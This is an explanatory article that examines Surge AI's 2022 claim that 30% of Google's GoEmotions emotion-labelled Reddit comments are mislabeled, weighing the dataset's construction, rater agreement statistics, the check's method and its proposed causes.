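# Surge AI's 2022 claim that 30% of Google's GoEmotions dataset is mislabeled

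## How Google built and labeled GoEmotions

GoEmotions is Google's collection of about 58,000 Reddit comments labeled by emotion. In July 2022 Edwin Chen, founder of the data-labeling company Surge AI, argued in a post that 30% of the dataset is mislabeled. The figure comes from a check of 1,000 comments, in which labelers on Surge AI's platform judged whether the original emotion was reasonably accurate.

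GoEmotions is a dataset for teaching computers to recognize emotion in short pieces of English. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, from Google Research, Stanford University and Amazon Alexa, introduced it in *GoEmotions* (2020) as the largest hand-labeled dataset of its kind. Their intended uses included chatbots and analyzing customer feedback. Each comment has one or more of 27 emotion labels, such as gratitude, annoyance or grief, or the label Neutral.

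Developers use labeled data like this to train and test classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into categories. They train a classifier on labeled comments until it can predict labels for new ones, then score it by comparing its predictions with the human labels on comments held back from training. Wrong labels can therefore both teach the classifier mistakes and make its score inaccurate. Google's *Datasets*, a teaching page for developers, suggests that several people may need to rate the same item. It also recommends that developers label 1,000 examples themselves as a check, without assuming that their own ratings are the correct ones.

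### Choosing the comments

The team started from a public dump of Reddit comments from 2005 to January 2019. They kept subreddits (Reddit's forums) with at least 10,000 comments and removed deleted and non-English comments. Reddit's users skew young and male, and its language skews toxic, so the team added several filters to keep models trained on the data from inheriting these biases.

The team used its own word lists to remove subreddits that were not safe for work and heavy in profanity, then any remaining comment with an offensive or adult term. It kept milder vulgar words because it considered them central to learning about negative emotions. Team members also read comments that mentioned identity and removed those they judged offensive toward an ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation or disability.

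The team also filtered comments by length and emotion. They kept comments of 3 to 30 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and removed some of those with the most common lengths, using the median of 12 tokens as the benchmark. Comments this short are often hard to understand without the surrounding conversation. To balance the emotions, the team trained a pilot model on 2,200 labeled comments and used it to predict the emotions in the rest. They excluded subreddits where more than 30% of comments looked neutral, or where fewer than 20% looked positive, negative or ambiguous. They also capped the number of comments from the most frequent emotions and the busiest subreddits. That left 315,000 comments from 482 subreddits, from which they drew a random sample for labeling. GoEmotions therefore has more apparent emotion than Reddit as a whole, and an error rate measured on it may not apply to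 ordinary Reddit comments.

### Choosing the emotions

The team wanted a list that covered both the emotions people express on Reddit and those known from psychology, but was short enough to use. They began with categories from earlier research on emotion and ran two pilot rounds, of 3,000 and 2,000 comments, in which raters could type in emotions missing from the list. Alon and Ko (2021) report 56 candidate emotions in *GoEmotions*, Google's blog post about the dataset. (Alon is listed as Movshovitz-Attias on the 2020 paper.) The team dropped boredom, doubt and calmness, among others, because raters seldom chose them, confused them with other emotions or could not detect them in text. They added emotions including pride, relief and remorse.

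The final list has 12 positive emotions, 11 negative ones and 4 that the team called ambiguous, such as surprise. Some labels are still similar in meaning. Annoyance, defined as "mild anger, irritation", is separate from anger, and nervousness is separate from fear. Demszky and colleagues acknowledge that their raters agreed partly because the team had picked categories that were easy to interpret.

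### What the raters did

Eighty-two raters labeled the comments, all of them native English speakers from India. Three raters judged each comment separately. If no two chose a label in common, the team sent the comment to two more. The number of comments per rater varied widely. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), a study of how to model raters who differ, reports an average of 2,371 with a standard deviation of 2,180.

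Google asked raters to identify the emotions that the writer of each comment was expressing. Raters had a definition and a few examples for each emotion, plus an emoji if one matched. They could select several emotions, but only if they were reasonably confident, and were to choose Neutral if they were not certain of any. They could also check a box to mark a comment as especially hard to label, and could then leave it without an emotion. 1.6% of the examples have this mark.

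Because of the rule about uncertainty, Neutral can mean either that a rater saw no emotion in a comment or that the rater suspected one but was not sure. Readers cannot tell which from the label alone. Neutral makes up 26% of all the labels.

Raters saw only the text of a comment, without its author, its subreddit or the post it answered. The team chose to withhold this information, which it had and partly published with the labels. Chen later made the missing context one of his main objections, along with the raters' distance from American culture. Raters did see the original people's names and religious terms, which the team replaced with placeholders in the published text after the rating was done.

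### From separate judgments to one label

Google published the results in two forms. The raw release keeps each rater's judgment of each comment in a separate row. According to Hugging Face's *GoEmotions*, the dataset's page on a widely used site for sharing data and models, it has 211,225 rows, which also include the subreddit and an identifier for the comment's parent. The filtered release, which developers normally use for training, keeps a label only if at least two raters chose it and drops any comment left without a label. Of the original 58,009 comments, 54,263 remain: 43,410 for training, 5,426 for tuning a model during development and 5,427 for the final test. Most of the remaining comments have a single label.

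The comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" in the dataset shows how much this rule can discard. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski looked up the five judgments of this comment.

| Rater | Emotions chosen |
|---|---|
| A | excitement, joy |
| B | approval, relief |
| C | admiration |
| D | gratitude |
| E | approval, desire |

No two raters gave the same answer. Approval was the only emotion that two raters chose, so it became the comment's only label in the filtered release, although the other three raters had not chosen it. The release dropped the other six emotions, which had one vote each. Approval is a defensible reading of the comment, but so are relief and excitement, which many readers would probably think of first. Someone who sees only the final label cannot tell that the raters disagreed.

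*Dealing with Disagreements* gives an average of 3.58 raters per comment in the filtered release. Since each comment went to either three or five people, about 29% of these comments must have gone to five, which under Google's procedure means that the first three raters had no label in common. When five people rated a comment, two votes for a label were no longer a majority, as they would be among three.

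The team expected the 3,746 comments without a shared label to contain the difficult and ambiguous cases, and released the raw data partly so that others could study them. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), for example, uses the same 82 raters' separate judgments.

### Google's evidence of quality

At least two raters shared a label on 94% of the comments, and at least three did on 31%. Alon and Ko cite the 94% as a sign of high agreement, but that measure is generous. By the arithmetic above, roughly two thirds of all comments had a shared label after three raters, and about another quarter got one only after two more people rated them. The 94% is also not evidence of high agreement in the filtered release, which includes only comments with a shared label.

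The paper's appendix reports a stricter measure, Cohen's kappa, which counts only agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. The team drew two ratings at random for each comment and computed kappa for each emotion. All 27 values were above zero, but only gratitude, love, amusement and admiration exceeded .4. Kappa was .187 for approval, the label that the September comment received.

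The number of raters needed depends on the purpose. In the Google Research post *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) report simulations with other datasets on subjects such as toxicity and offensiveness. They found that three to five raters per item are often too few to capture the range of opinion, which may require more than ten. For testing a model against the majority vote, adding items generally helps more than adding raters.

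The paper's main statistical argument uses Principal Preserved Component Analysis (PPCA), a method for finding which distinctions remain when the raters change. The team excluded Neutral and kept the comments that still had at least three ratings. For each comment, they randomly split the raters into two groups and averaged the judgments within each group. This gave two tables, X and Y, with a row for every comment and a column for every emotion. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the combinations of columns that vary most within a single table, which may reflect one person's habits. PPCA finds combinations that rise and fall together in both tables, which are the eigenvectors of XᵀY + YᵀX. One such combination might be high joy with low anger, meaning that when one group rated a comment that way, the other tended to as well.

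The team repeated this with one rater left out each time, and tested whether that rater's judgments correlated with the others' on each combination after controlling for the earlier combinations. All 27 combinations passed, with p-values below 0.0000015 after correction for the number of tests. Since 27 emotions allow at most 27 independent combinations, the raters as a group did not treat any emotion as a duplicate of another. An earlier study of emotion in speech found only 12 significant dimensions among 30 categories.

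This is good evidence that the 27 labels mean something distinct to the people who applied them, but weaker evidence about any single label. A slight tendency counts as highly significant if nearly all raters share it. Raters who misread an expression in the same way would also pass the test, because rater agreement, however it is measured, shows consistency rather than correctness.

Finally, the team trained a classifier using BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018, to see whether a machine could learn the labels. They scored the classifier by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (P) and recall (R). Precision is the share of the classifier's uses of a label that match the reference labels, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the classifier finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so both false and missed labels lower it. For gratitude, precision of .79 and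 recall of .95 gave an F1 of .86. For approval, precision was .26, so about three in four of the classifier's uses of that label did not match the filtered release.

The classifier's average F1 score over all 28 labels was .46. Demszky and colleagues report results for each emotion, and the classifier mostly did well on the emotions the raters had agreed on.

| Emotion | Rater agreement (Cohen's kappa) | BERT's F1 in 2020 |
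|---|---|---|
| gratitude | .749 | .86 |
| love | .555 | .78 |
| amusement | .474 | .80 |
| fear | .394 | .60 |
| anger | .307 | .47 |
| approval | .187 | .36 |
| annoyance | .192 | .34 |
| grief | .095 | .00 |

Vocabulary explains part of the pattern. "Thanks" signals gratitude and "lol" signals amusement, while grief and nervousness have few such markers, and the paper suggests that such emotions may need more context to interpret. Rarity also matters. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, counted 12,823 training comments labeled only Neutral and 39 labeled only grief. The average gives every label equal weight, so a few rare emotions can lower it. When Google's team merged the emotions into six broad families plus Neutral, the score rose to .64.

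BERT's F1 of .46 therefore does not estimate how many labels are wrong. It is also not low by human standards. Kucharski scored the individual raters against the filtered labels and found that BERT outperformed 87% of them. In his view, the model had at best learned the rule Google used to combine the votes, rather than how to understand what the writers felt.

Classifiers have improved since these 2020 results. *Emo Pillars* (Shvets, 2025) reached .55 with a model trained first on artificial examples and then on GoEmotions. However, a generally capable model does not necessarily match these labels. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), a comparison on four broad emotions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored .81 for joy and .34 for fear on the GoEmotions comments.

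Demszky and colleagues concluded that their analysis showed the annotations were reliable, and Google repeated this in its 2021 post. In the paper's disclaimer, the researchers also stated that the dataset contains biases and does not represent global diversity. They listed possible sources of bias, including Reddit and its users, the word lists behind the filters, unconscious bias in judging which comments about identity were offensive, and the annotators, who "were all native English speakers from India". They added, "All these likely affect labeling, precision, and recall for a trained model."

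## Surge AI's check of 1,000 comments

Google's researchers judged the labels mainly by how consistently their raters used them. Surge AI instead asked other people whether they accepted the labels Google had published.

### Chen and his company

Chen founded Surge AI in 2020, after working on AI at Google, Facebook and Twitter. In *Surge*, the blog post that introduced the company, he recalled waiting three months for outside firms to label 10,000 rows of text and finding that half the labels were "complete spam". He also wrote that Surge had improved customers' models by 50% "simply by relabeling their existing datasets". Finding many errors in a well-known dataset is therefore good advertising for the company. The GoEmotions post ends by inviting readers to work with Surge AI's platform if they have struggled to get good data.

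Surge AI had already criticized Google in January 2022, in a post asking whether Google Search was deteriorating. Plushcap's *Surge AI on HN* lists it among the company's posts that drew attention on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Google is now a large customer. Contrary Research's 2026 investor profile of Surge AI puts Google's contract at more than $100 million a year and Surge AI's 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion. The profile also repeats the 30% figure as fact.

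Surge AI's commercial interest does not make the figure wrong, but readers need to know how the company wrote the question, supplied the judges and picked the examples.

### How the check worked

Chen describes the method in two sentences, which The Next Web's *Scathing study exposes Google's harmful approach to AI development* (2022) quoted in full in the week of publication. Surge AI had trained a model on GoEmotions and "noticed deep quality issues". It then took 1,000 random comments and asked the data labelers on its platform, whom it calls Surgers, whether the original emotion was "reasonably accurate". It found "strong errors" in 308 of the comments. Chen rounded this to 30% and called that share of the dataset "severely mislabeled".

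He gave a similar account to Diebold in September 2022, in *5 Q's for Edwin Chen, CEO of Surge AI*, an interview for the Center for Data Innovation. He said the model had performed "shockingly poorly", so the company's first thought was to investigate the data. The sample size, the random draw and the 30% are the same in both accounts, but the wording differs a little. In the interview, he said "our team" judged whether each emotion was a "reasonable fit", and he called the failures simply "mislabeled". Since Chen was describing the same check, the interview does not independently confirm the result.

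The model's poor performance doesn't confirm the 30% figure either. Chen gives no score for it, and Google's own classifier had averaged an F1 of only .46, partly because some emotions are rare or hard to detect. Poor performance was a good reason to inspect the labels, but Surge AI could have expected it even if most of the labels were right.

The best feature of the check is its random sample, which can support an estimate of the error rate in the whole dataset, provided that the Surgers judged the comments well. For *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026), by contrast, researchers selected suspicious items from several emotion datasets and had a language model look for unsupported and missing labels. They changed the labels of 31 GoEmotions training comments, but warned that their sample could not be used to estimate how common errors were, because they had filled it with likely ones.

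With 308 errors in 1,000 comments, the standard error is √(0.308 × 0.692 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 34%. Across the full dataset of 58,000 comments, that would mean roughly 16,000 to 20,000 errors.

This interval covers only the luck of the draw. If Surgers were too strict or too lenient, checking all 58,000 comments would have repeated the same bias. Let *p* be the true share of bad labels, *d* the share of bad labels that Surgers reject, and *f* the share of good labels that they reject by mistake. The share they reject overall is then

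*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If Surgers caught 90% of the bad labels but also rejected 15% of the good ones, a result of 30.8% would mean that about 21% of the labels were bad. If they instead caught 60% of the bad labels and rejected 5% of the good ones, the true share would be about 47%. These rates are invented, since Chen doesn't report the data needed to calculate the real ones, but they show that moderate errors in judging can matter more than the sampling error.

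### The examples

Chen introduces the list as 25 mislabeled comments, but the current version of the post has only 19. Google had given eight of them negative labels, seven positive labels and four the Neutral label. Chen also sorts the errors into six types. These eight comments cover all six types.

| Type of error | Comment | Google's label |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | hell yeah my brother | annoyance |
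| Idiom | Nobody has the money to. What a joke | joy |
| Idiom | [NAME] wept. | sadness |
| Sarcasm | Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite. | love |
| Basic English | These 2 are repulsive little kids | approval |
| US politics | But muh narrative! Orange man caused this!!!!! | Neutral |
| US politics | KAMALA 2020!!!!!! | Neutral |
| Reddit jokes | Hi dying, I'm dad! | Neutral |

Some of these labels are close to the opposite of what the writer meant. "Hell yeah my brother" is friendly and enthusiastic, and Chen suggests labeling it approval or excitement. "What a joke" expresses contempt or frustration, and the remark about cold McDonald's is almost certainly sarcastic. Unfamiliarity with American culture could explain some of these labels, but it could hardly explain why a comment calling children repulsive was labeled approval, which Google defined as having or expressing a favorable opinion.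 Chen's only explanation for that label is careless work.

The Neutral labels are less clearly wrong than an anger label on an affectionate comment. "KAMALA 2020!!!!!!" looks like enthusiastic support for Kamala Harris, but it could be a joke or a taunt, and Chen acknowledges that the raters may have lacked context. A rater who couldn't decide between excitement and mockery would have been following Google's instructions by choosing Neutral.

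The same applies, less strongly, to the other two. "Orange man" is Donald Trump, and "muh" mocks the people who blame him, so the comment is clearly not neutral. It is harder to decide whether it expresses amusement, annoyance or disapproval. "Hi dying, I'm dad!" is a standard pun on someone's complaint that they are dying. Chen prefers the label amusement, which Google defined as finding something funny or being entertained. That fits most people who make such a joke, though the joke is the only evidence of what this writer felt.

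"[NAME] wept." is uncertain for another reason. Chen reads it as the exclamation "Jesus wept" and supposes that the raters thought someone was really crying. His reading is plausible, but the raters had seen the name, which is masked in the published text. Unless the Surgers looked up the comment on Reddit, they knew less about it than the raters did.

One of the sarcasm cases may be sincere. Chen objects to the label love for a comment that begins "I love when they send in the wrong meat", whose writer adds that this has happened to them only once. A customer who had received a better cut by mistake might mean it.

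The list also cannot show how the 308 errors divide among the six types, because Chen does not say that he chose the examples at random, and some may not come from the sample. Two of the examples, "LETS FUCKING GOOOOO" and "you almost blew my fucking mind there", had appeared in a Surge AI post about profanity in January 2022. If the company drew its 1,000 comments after that, the chance that both would turn up again was about 1 in 3,400. Either the check was at least six months old in July, or Surge AI found some examples another way.

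### What Chen leaves out

Surgers judged whether each label was reasonably accurate, but Chen reports the number of "strong errors" without defining the term. The Surgers may have graded the errors by severity, or someone at the company may have sorted them afterwards. In either case, there were probably milder errors too, and the total would be above 308. But if every rejected label counted as a strong error, the 308 include borderline cases, and "severely mislabeled" is an exaggeration.

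Chen also does not say how many Surgers judged each comment or how often they agreed. Suppose again that each Surger wrongly rejects 15% of good labels, and that three judge every comment independently. They will reject about 39% of the good labels if one objection is enough to count a label as wrong, but about 6% if at least two must object.

The result also depends on which Surgers checked the comments. In a later passage about relabeling the dataset, Chen describes a team of native speakers of US English who used Reddit and other social media heavily. Surge AI tested them on sarcasm, idioms, profanity and memes, and admitted only those who understood comments such as the one about "orange man". Chen does not say whether the same team checked the 1,000 comments. If it did, its members probably caught errors that other people would miss. But they had also qualified by giving the readings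 that Surge AI considered correct, so they would be more likely to reject labels that conflicted with the company's view of an ambiguous comment.

It is also unknown whether Surgers saw the context of each comment, which Google had withheld from its raters. If they did, they could have rejected labels that were reasonable readings of the text alone. Those labels would still be wrong about what the writer felt, and a developer would still want to know about them, but the 30% figure would partly reflect the missing context rather than poor work by the raters. If Surgers did not see the context, they had to guess as the raters did, and could have rejected correct labels or accepted wrong ones.

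The error rate may also depend on which of the two releases Surge sampled. The raw release includes labels that only one rater chose, so a sample from it would probably contain more errors than the filtered data that developers normally use. In that case, 30.8% would be too high for the filtered data. Chen refers to 58,000 comments, which is the number before filtering, but people also use that number for the dataset in general.

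The comment about the blown mind adds to the doubt, because Surge AI listed its label as anger in the January post and as annoyance in the July one. The comment may have both labels, Surge AI may have used individual raters' judgments in at least one of the posts, or one of the posts may contain a mistake.

In Google's data, 17% of the comments have more than one label, but Chen writes of "the original emotion" as if each comment had only one. It is unclear whether a comment would count as an error if a Surger accepted one of its labels and rejected another.

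The treatment of Neutral could have a larger effect. It makes up 26% of all labels, so a random 1,000 comments should include at least about 250 with that label. Chen gives no breakdown by label, but if Surgers rejected a third of those, Neutral alone would account for more than 80 of the 308 errors. In many of these cases, the raters could have been following the instruction to choose Neutral when uncertain.

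Surgers also judged labels they could already see, rather than choosing their own. With 28 options, two careful people will often choose differently. Someone labeling the comment about waiting since September might choose excitement, yet accept approval when asked whether it is reasonable. This check should therefore wrongly flag fewer labels than a comparison with fresh labels would. Seeing a label can also make people too accepting, because it suggests an interpretation they would not have thought of, and that would have kept the figure down. But Surgers who knew that their employer suspected the labels might have looked harder for faults, and Chen does not say what they knew.

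The question also did not cover missing labels. A label can be reasonably accurate even if the comment expresses a second, stronger emotion that the raters missed. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* looked for missing labels as well as unsupported ones. Judging by Chen's description of its method, Surge AI did not check for missing labels.

Publishing the 1,000 judgments would have settled several of these points. In January, Surge AI had released the 1,000 social media posts it used to test a toxicity filter, but Chen mentions no similar release for GoEmotions.

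### Why rater agreement does not refute the finding

Google's evidence of rater agreement cannot fill these gaps, because raters who agree may share a misreading.

Individual raters' votes, in a copy of the raw data on Hugging Face, show how this can happen. One writer pretends to be outraged that someone would "discuss the disgustingly unhealthy and dangerous lifestyle I pursue", and ends with "/s", which Reddit users add to mark sarcasm. Two of the three raters chose anger, so anger became the label. Two of three raters chose sadness for "Help! It's an educated brown woman! Help meeeeee!", which reads as mockery of people who fear such women. Another writer quotes a line about personal hygiene and adds, "Kills me every time." None of the five people who rated this comment chose amusement, and it was labeled annoyance on the basis of two votes.

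These cases support Chen's claim that raters missed jokes and sarcasm, but they do not show how often. In the same data, all three raters labeled a joke about how freely people in Scotland use the word "fuckin'" as Neutral, contrary to Chen's suggestion that raters mistook "any profanity" for a negative emotion. All three also recognized the amusement in "Lol, hold my craft beer."

The agreement between raters is evidence that they didn't click at random. Three people choosing one label each from 28 equally likely options would share a label about 10% of the time. The real labels are not equally common, so the rate expected by chance would be higher than 10%, but roughly two thirds of the comments had a shared label after three ratings. If Surge AI sampled the filtered release, at least two raters had chosen every label that the Surgers rejected. An error rate near 30% would then mean that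 raters often shared a misreading, or that Surgers often rejected defensible labels. If Surge AI sampled the raw release, many of the errors could be the choices of single raters.

### Google's toxicity and spam filters

Chen then argues that, with labels like these, it is no surprise that Google's toxicity filter is "merely a profanity detector" or that Gmail's spam filter is getting worse. He offers no evidence that Google trained either filter on GoEmotions. Demszky and colleagues mention detecting harmful online behavior as a possible application of emotion data, but do not report that any Google product used GoEmotions.

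The company's complaint about toxicity is supported by its January test of Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how likely a comment is to be toxic. Replacing the swear words in a sentence praising an album lowered its score from 0.93 to 0.25. Surge AI's labelers then collected 500 harmless social media posts with profanity and 500 toxic ones. Perspective scored 61% of the harmless posts and 87% of the toxic ones above 0.9. That is a high rate of false alarms, but a tool that only detected profanity would have scored the two groups about equally, since both contained profanity.

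None of this connects Perspective's faults to GoEmotions, and the dates make it unlikely that the dataset caused them. Fortune (2017) attributed Perspective's alleged bias to swearing and other offensive language in its training data nearly three years before Google's researchers introduced GoEmotions. Google could have added the dataset later, but Chen does not show that it did. Surge AI also had a commercial interest, since it sells its own toxicity data in more than 20 languages.

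Chen offers even less evidence about Gmail, showing only one email that he considers obvious spam. That cannot establish that the filter has become worse over time, let alone that emotion labels are the reason. At most, he can argue by analogy that a company careless with one dataset may be careless with others. To test that, he would have had to examine how Google labeled the data for its filters.

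## Missing context and raters from India as causes of the errors

Chen blames the errors on two features of Google's method, which gave raters no context and used only raters from India. Surge AI's post calls these "Problem #1" and "Problem #2" and quotes Google's paper as evidence of each. Either could plausibly cause errors, but Chen does not measure how many of the 308 each caused.

### Missing context

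Chen's clearest example is the comment "his traps hide the fucking sun", which hardly makes sense on its own. It comes from r/nattyorjuice, a bodybuilding subreddit, where "traps" are the trapezius muscles between the neck and the shoulders. A reader who knows this still can't tell whom the writer means. The comment was a reply to a photograph of a very muscular man, and anyone who has seen the photograph will probably take the comment as exaggerated praise. Of Google's labels, admiration fits best, though amusement is also possible.

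According to Chen, the dataset labels this comment both neutral and anger, though an earlier Surge AI post mentions only anger. A rater who chose neutral because the comment baffled them was following Google's instructions. Anger was more likely a guess based on the swear word. Context would probably have prevented both labels, but only the anger label suggests that a rater was too confident.

Demszky and colleagues at Google also suspected that context mattered, because raters tended to agree less on emotions without telltale words. They scored how strongly each word was associated with an emotion and treated scores above 3 as highly significant. "Thanks" scored 75 for gratitude, but the top word for grief, "died", scored only 6. Rarity doesn't fully explain the low agreement, since fear is also rare and raters agreed on it fairly well. But the researchers did not test whether context mattered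 by showing it to some of the raters.

Wallace and colleagues had tried something similar with irony in 2014. *Effectiveness of Data-Driven Induction of Semantic Spaces and Traditional Classifiers* (2019) reports that three university students labeled each of about 3,000 Reddit comments and could ask to see earlier comments or related pages. The researchers recorded every request and whether the student then changed the label. The students often asked for context on the same comments that a classifier got wrong, according to *Computational Sarcasm Analysis on Social Media* (2022), a review of the field. This supports Chen's first cause, missing context, but a request for context does not prove that the initial label was wrong.

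### Adding context with a language model

*Context Unlocks Emotions* (Yang, Kommineni and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to try to make up for the missing context in GoEmotions. One of its examples, "Noooo not the booze", is labeled Neutral. The writer might have spilled a drink or run out, which would suggest sadness or disappointment. Or they might simply be turning down a drink.

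Yang and colleagues defined good context in terms of the set of readings that an audience could reasonably give a comment (*I*) and the set that remains after someone adds text (*I′*). The added text is faithful if *I′* is a subset of *I*, and unambiguous if every reading in *I′* leads to the same labels. They could not measure either property directly, so they used the definition to guide their prompts.

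They first asked each model whether a comment conveyed its existing label well, and drew 1,000 comments at random from those that got a "no". GPT-4's sample included 407 comments labeled Neutral, though Neutral makes up only 26% of all labels in the dataset. They then told the model to add one or two sentences conveying the existing label and no other emotion, without using any of the emotion words. Finally, people recruited online rated how well the comments expressed their labels, from 1 to 5. No one saw both versions of the same comment.

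| Label | Original comment | With GPT-4's sentences |
|---|---|---|
| admiration | 2.93 | 3.71 |
| approval | 2.74 | 3.64 |
| anger | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| amusement | 3.10 | 3.46 |
| Neutral | 2.68 | 3.13 |
| disapproval | 2.44 | 3.00 |

The average rose for all nine labels in the survey, and the increase was statistically significant for all but amusement and disapproval. Classifiers trained on the longer comments also did better on most tests with other emotion datasets, but results were mixed on tests of whether a text was positive, negative or neutral.

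These gains don't show that Google's raters would have chosen better labels with context. GPT-4 wrote its sentences to fit the existing label, so it could make a wrong label look right. One comment reads, "Maaaan, that woman is crazy! And the straightjacket type!" Its label is admiration, so GPT-4 added praise for the woman's "unwavering dedication and passion". The real conversation might have shown that the writer was mocking her. Yang and colleagues left using actual subreddits to future work.

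The ratings of the original comments are more relevant to Chen's claim. They averaged below the midpoint of 3 for six of the nine labels, so people often found the emotion only weakly expressed. But these averages can't be used to estimate an error rate for the whole dataset, because GPT-4 had selected comments whose labels seemed to fit poorly.

Yang and colleagues also found that GPT-4 kept reusing certain words in its added sentences, such as "truly" for admiration and "infuriating" for anger. Shvets saw a risk that classifiers would learn these narrow patterns. For Emo Pillars, Shvets instead had a language model invent lines for characters in the plots of films, books and television shows. This produced 300,000 examples without context and 100,000 with it. The model also rewrote the lines that came with context so that their emotion depended more on it. For example, a pilot's line that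 had begun "I'm really scared right now" became "I'm not sure what to do. I need to land this plane."

On these rewritten lines, classifiers that used the context scored two to three percentage points higher than those that did not, a modest gain for examples designed to need context. Three annotators who checked 200 of the examples with context still disagreed, reaching a kappa of only .365. Even when context can clarify a word such as "traps", it does not always determine which of 28 labels fits best.

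### Raters from India

Chen quotes the paper's statement that all the raters were "native English speakers from India", yet he attributes the sadness label on "[NAME] wept." to "non-fluent labelers". The paper is the authority on whom Google hired, so Chen is wrong to call the raters non-fluent.

His argument doesn't depend on that mistake. Its stronger form is that the raters spoke English but didn't know enough about American slang and politics or Reddit's jokes. A native English speaker in India may not know that "bae" is a term of affection, and so may miss the mock outrage in "[NAME] is bae, how dare you," which Google labeled anger. The earlier Surge AI post gives a political example, a comment that compares Republicanism to a religion and calls conservative talk radio "its evangelism". The comment is labeled approval, although most Americans would recognize it as criticism.

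Google's paper does not explain why the company hired raters in India, but a footnote defends the choice by citing a 2019 study by Cowen, Laukka and colleagues, *The primacy of categories in the recognition of 12 emotions in speech prosody*. Alan Cowen is also one of the GoEmotions researchers. American and Indian participants listened to 2,519 recordings by 100 actors from five cultures and judged the emotion in each voice. The study found at least 12 kinds of emotion that listeners in both countries could distinguish.

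This finding is weak support for using the same raters on Reddit comments. Prosody is the melody, rhythm and loudness of speech, and a listener can hear anger in a voice without knowing who "Orange man" is. Written sarcasm has no tone of voice to reveal it, and readers often need to have seen a meme before to understand it. The finding is also about which emotions the two groups can tell apart, and they could make all the same distinctions but still disagree about a particular joke. Demszky and colleagues listed the cross-cultural robustness of emotion ratings as a subject for future work.

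A more relevant test predates Google's dataset. In *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?* (2016), Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked two Indian linguists to label 2,278 tweets and 5,854 American forum posts as sarcastic or not. American annotators had already labeled both sets. The linguists had more than 8,000 hours of experience labeling English texts, and they looked up unfamiliar slang online.

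| Agreement (Cohen's kappa) | Tweets | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two linguists | .686 | .700 |
| First linguist and the American labels | .524 | .569 |
| Second linguist and the American labels | .508 | .288 |

The linguists agreed with each other more than with the Americans, whose agreement among themselves on the tweets was .81. The linguists had some of the difficulties Chen describes. They had to look up Terri Schiavo, the woman at the center of an American right-to-die case, and were unsure whether a question about "gun free zones" was sarcastic. But they also wanted more context for "I have the worlds best neighbors!", which takes no knowledge of America to understand.

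Joshi and colleagues then trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the American labels. Accuracy on the tweets was 80.5% with American training labels and about 74% with Indian ones. The differences were not statistically significant for either the tweets or the forum posts, so it is unclear whether the Indian labels made the classifiers worse. The study also used only two linguists, who differed considerably from each other on the forum posts, so it can't show how Indian raters in general would do. Still, it is better evidence for Chen's second cause than anything in his post, because it compares labels from the two countries on the same texts.

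*CULEMO* (2025) offers less direct support. Annotators in six countries assigned emotions to the same 400 events, and the majority labels from India and Germany matched for only 29% of them, the lowest rate for any pair of countries. However, even the best-matched pairs agreed on only 55%, and some of the disagreement may come from translation because the annotators worked in different languages.

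Using American raters would not remove the problem entirely. *iSarcasm* (2019) warns that labels from any third party may not reflect what the writer intended. This applies to Surgers as well as Google's raters.

### Why the post cannot separate the causes

Chen infers the causes from individual comments. He explains eight of his 19 examples with a sentence that begins "likely because", and he used the same words when Diebold interviewed him two months later. He did not ask any raters why they chose a label, or compare raters from different countries.

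Either cause could explain many of his examples. For "KAMALA 2020!!!!!!", he suggests that the raters either didn't know who Kamala Harris was or lacked context. An Indian bodybuilder might understand "traps" better than an American who has never been to a gym. To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare raters in India and the United States, each with and without context. Google's labels come only from Indian raters without context. Researchers could try to recover the conversations from the subreddits and parent identifiers in the raw release.

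The cause is clearer for a few comments. Two raters chose anger for the mock complaint about an "unhealthy and dangerous lifestyle", although its writer had marked it as sarcastic with "/s". The raters should not have needed more context, but familiarity with Reddit would have helped them.

Other errors fit neither cause. Raters labeled "These 2 are repulsive little kids" as approval, which Chen could attribute only to careless work. They also labeled as optimism a comment whose writer wishes their mother had protected them from a "horrible" grandmother.

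Hasty reading could explain some of these errors. In at least seven of Chen's 19 examples, the comment contains one of the five words that Google's researchers found most typical of its label. Raters labeled "Hard to be sad these days when I got this guy with me" as sadness, for which the top word is "sad", and a sarcastic "I hope you're trolling" as optimism, for which the top word is "hope". "Dare" is on the list for anger, and "favorite", from the complaint about cold McDonald's, is on the list for love. Raters who skimmed for emotional words would make such mistakes wherever they lived. The pattern is only suggestive, because Chen chose the examples and the word lists come from the labels he disputes.

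Chen also gives a broader explanation, which would account for careless work. He accuses Google of throwing "warm bodies" at labeling, and he told Diebold that large technology companies lack the tools to do it well. His criticism is of Google's management, and it would apply equally to a badly run team of Americans.

### Surge AI's remedy

Surge AI says it relabeled the dataset using its team of American Reddit users who had passed the entry tests. It also double-checked comments where its AI's prediction differed from the human label. This check can catch careless errors, such as an approval label on an insult, but it would miss any comment to which the model and the labeler gave the same wrong label.

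These steps address the raters' backgrounds and the quality of their work. They don't include showing raters the subreddit, the parent post or the image, although missing context was Chen's first objection. He does say that a good labeling platform with this context would not have mislabeled the "traps" comment, so Surge AI may have provided it.

Chen's post gives no measured results for the remedy, such as how often the new raters agreed, how many labels they changed, or whether a classifier trained on their labels did better. Even a large improvement would not have shown which cause mattered more, because Surge AI changed the raters' nationality, their experience of Reddit, the entry tests and the checking all at once.

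## Reactions to the post and other tests of the labels

Surge AI's post received 334 points and 144 comments on Hacker News, in a discussion dated July 14, 2022, according to Plushcap. Only the company's January post about Google Search scored higher on the site. Four days later, *Briefly* (2022), a list of links on the New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat, described Google's emotion data as something that "appears to be badly wrong" and added "Inconceivable!", but did not report an independent check of the labels.

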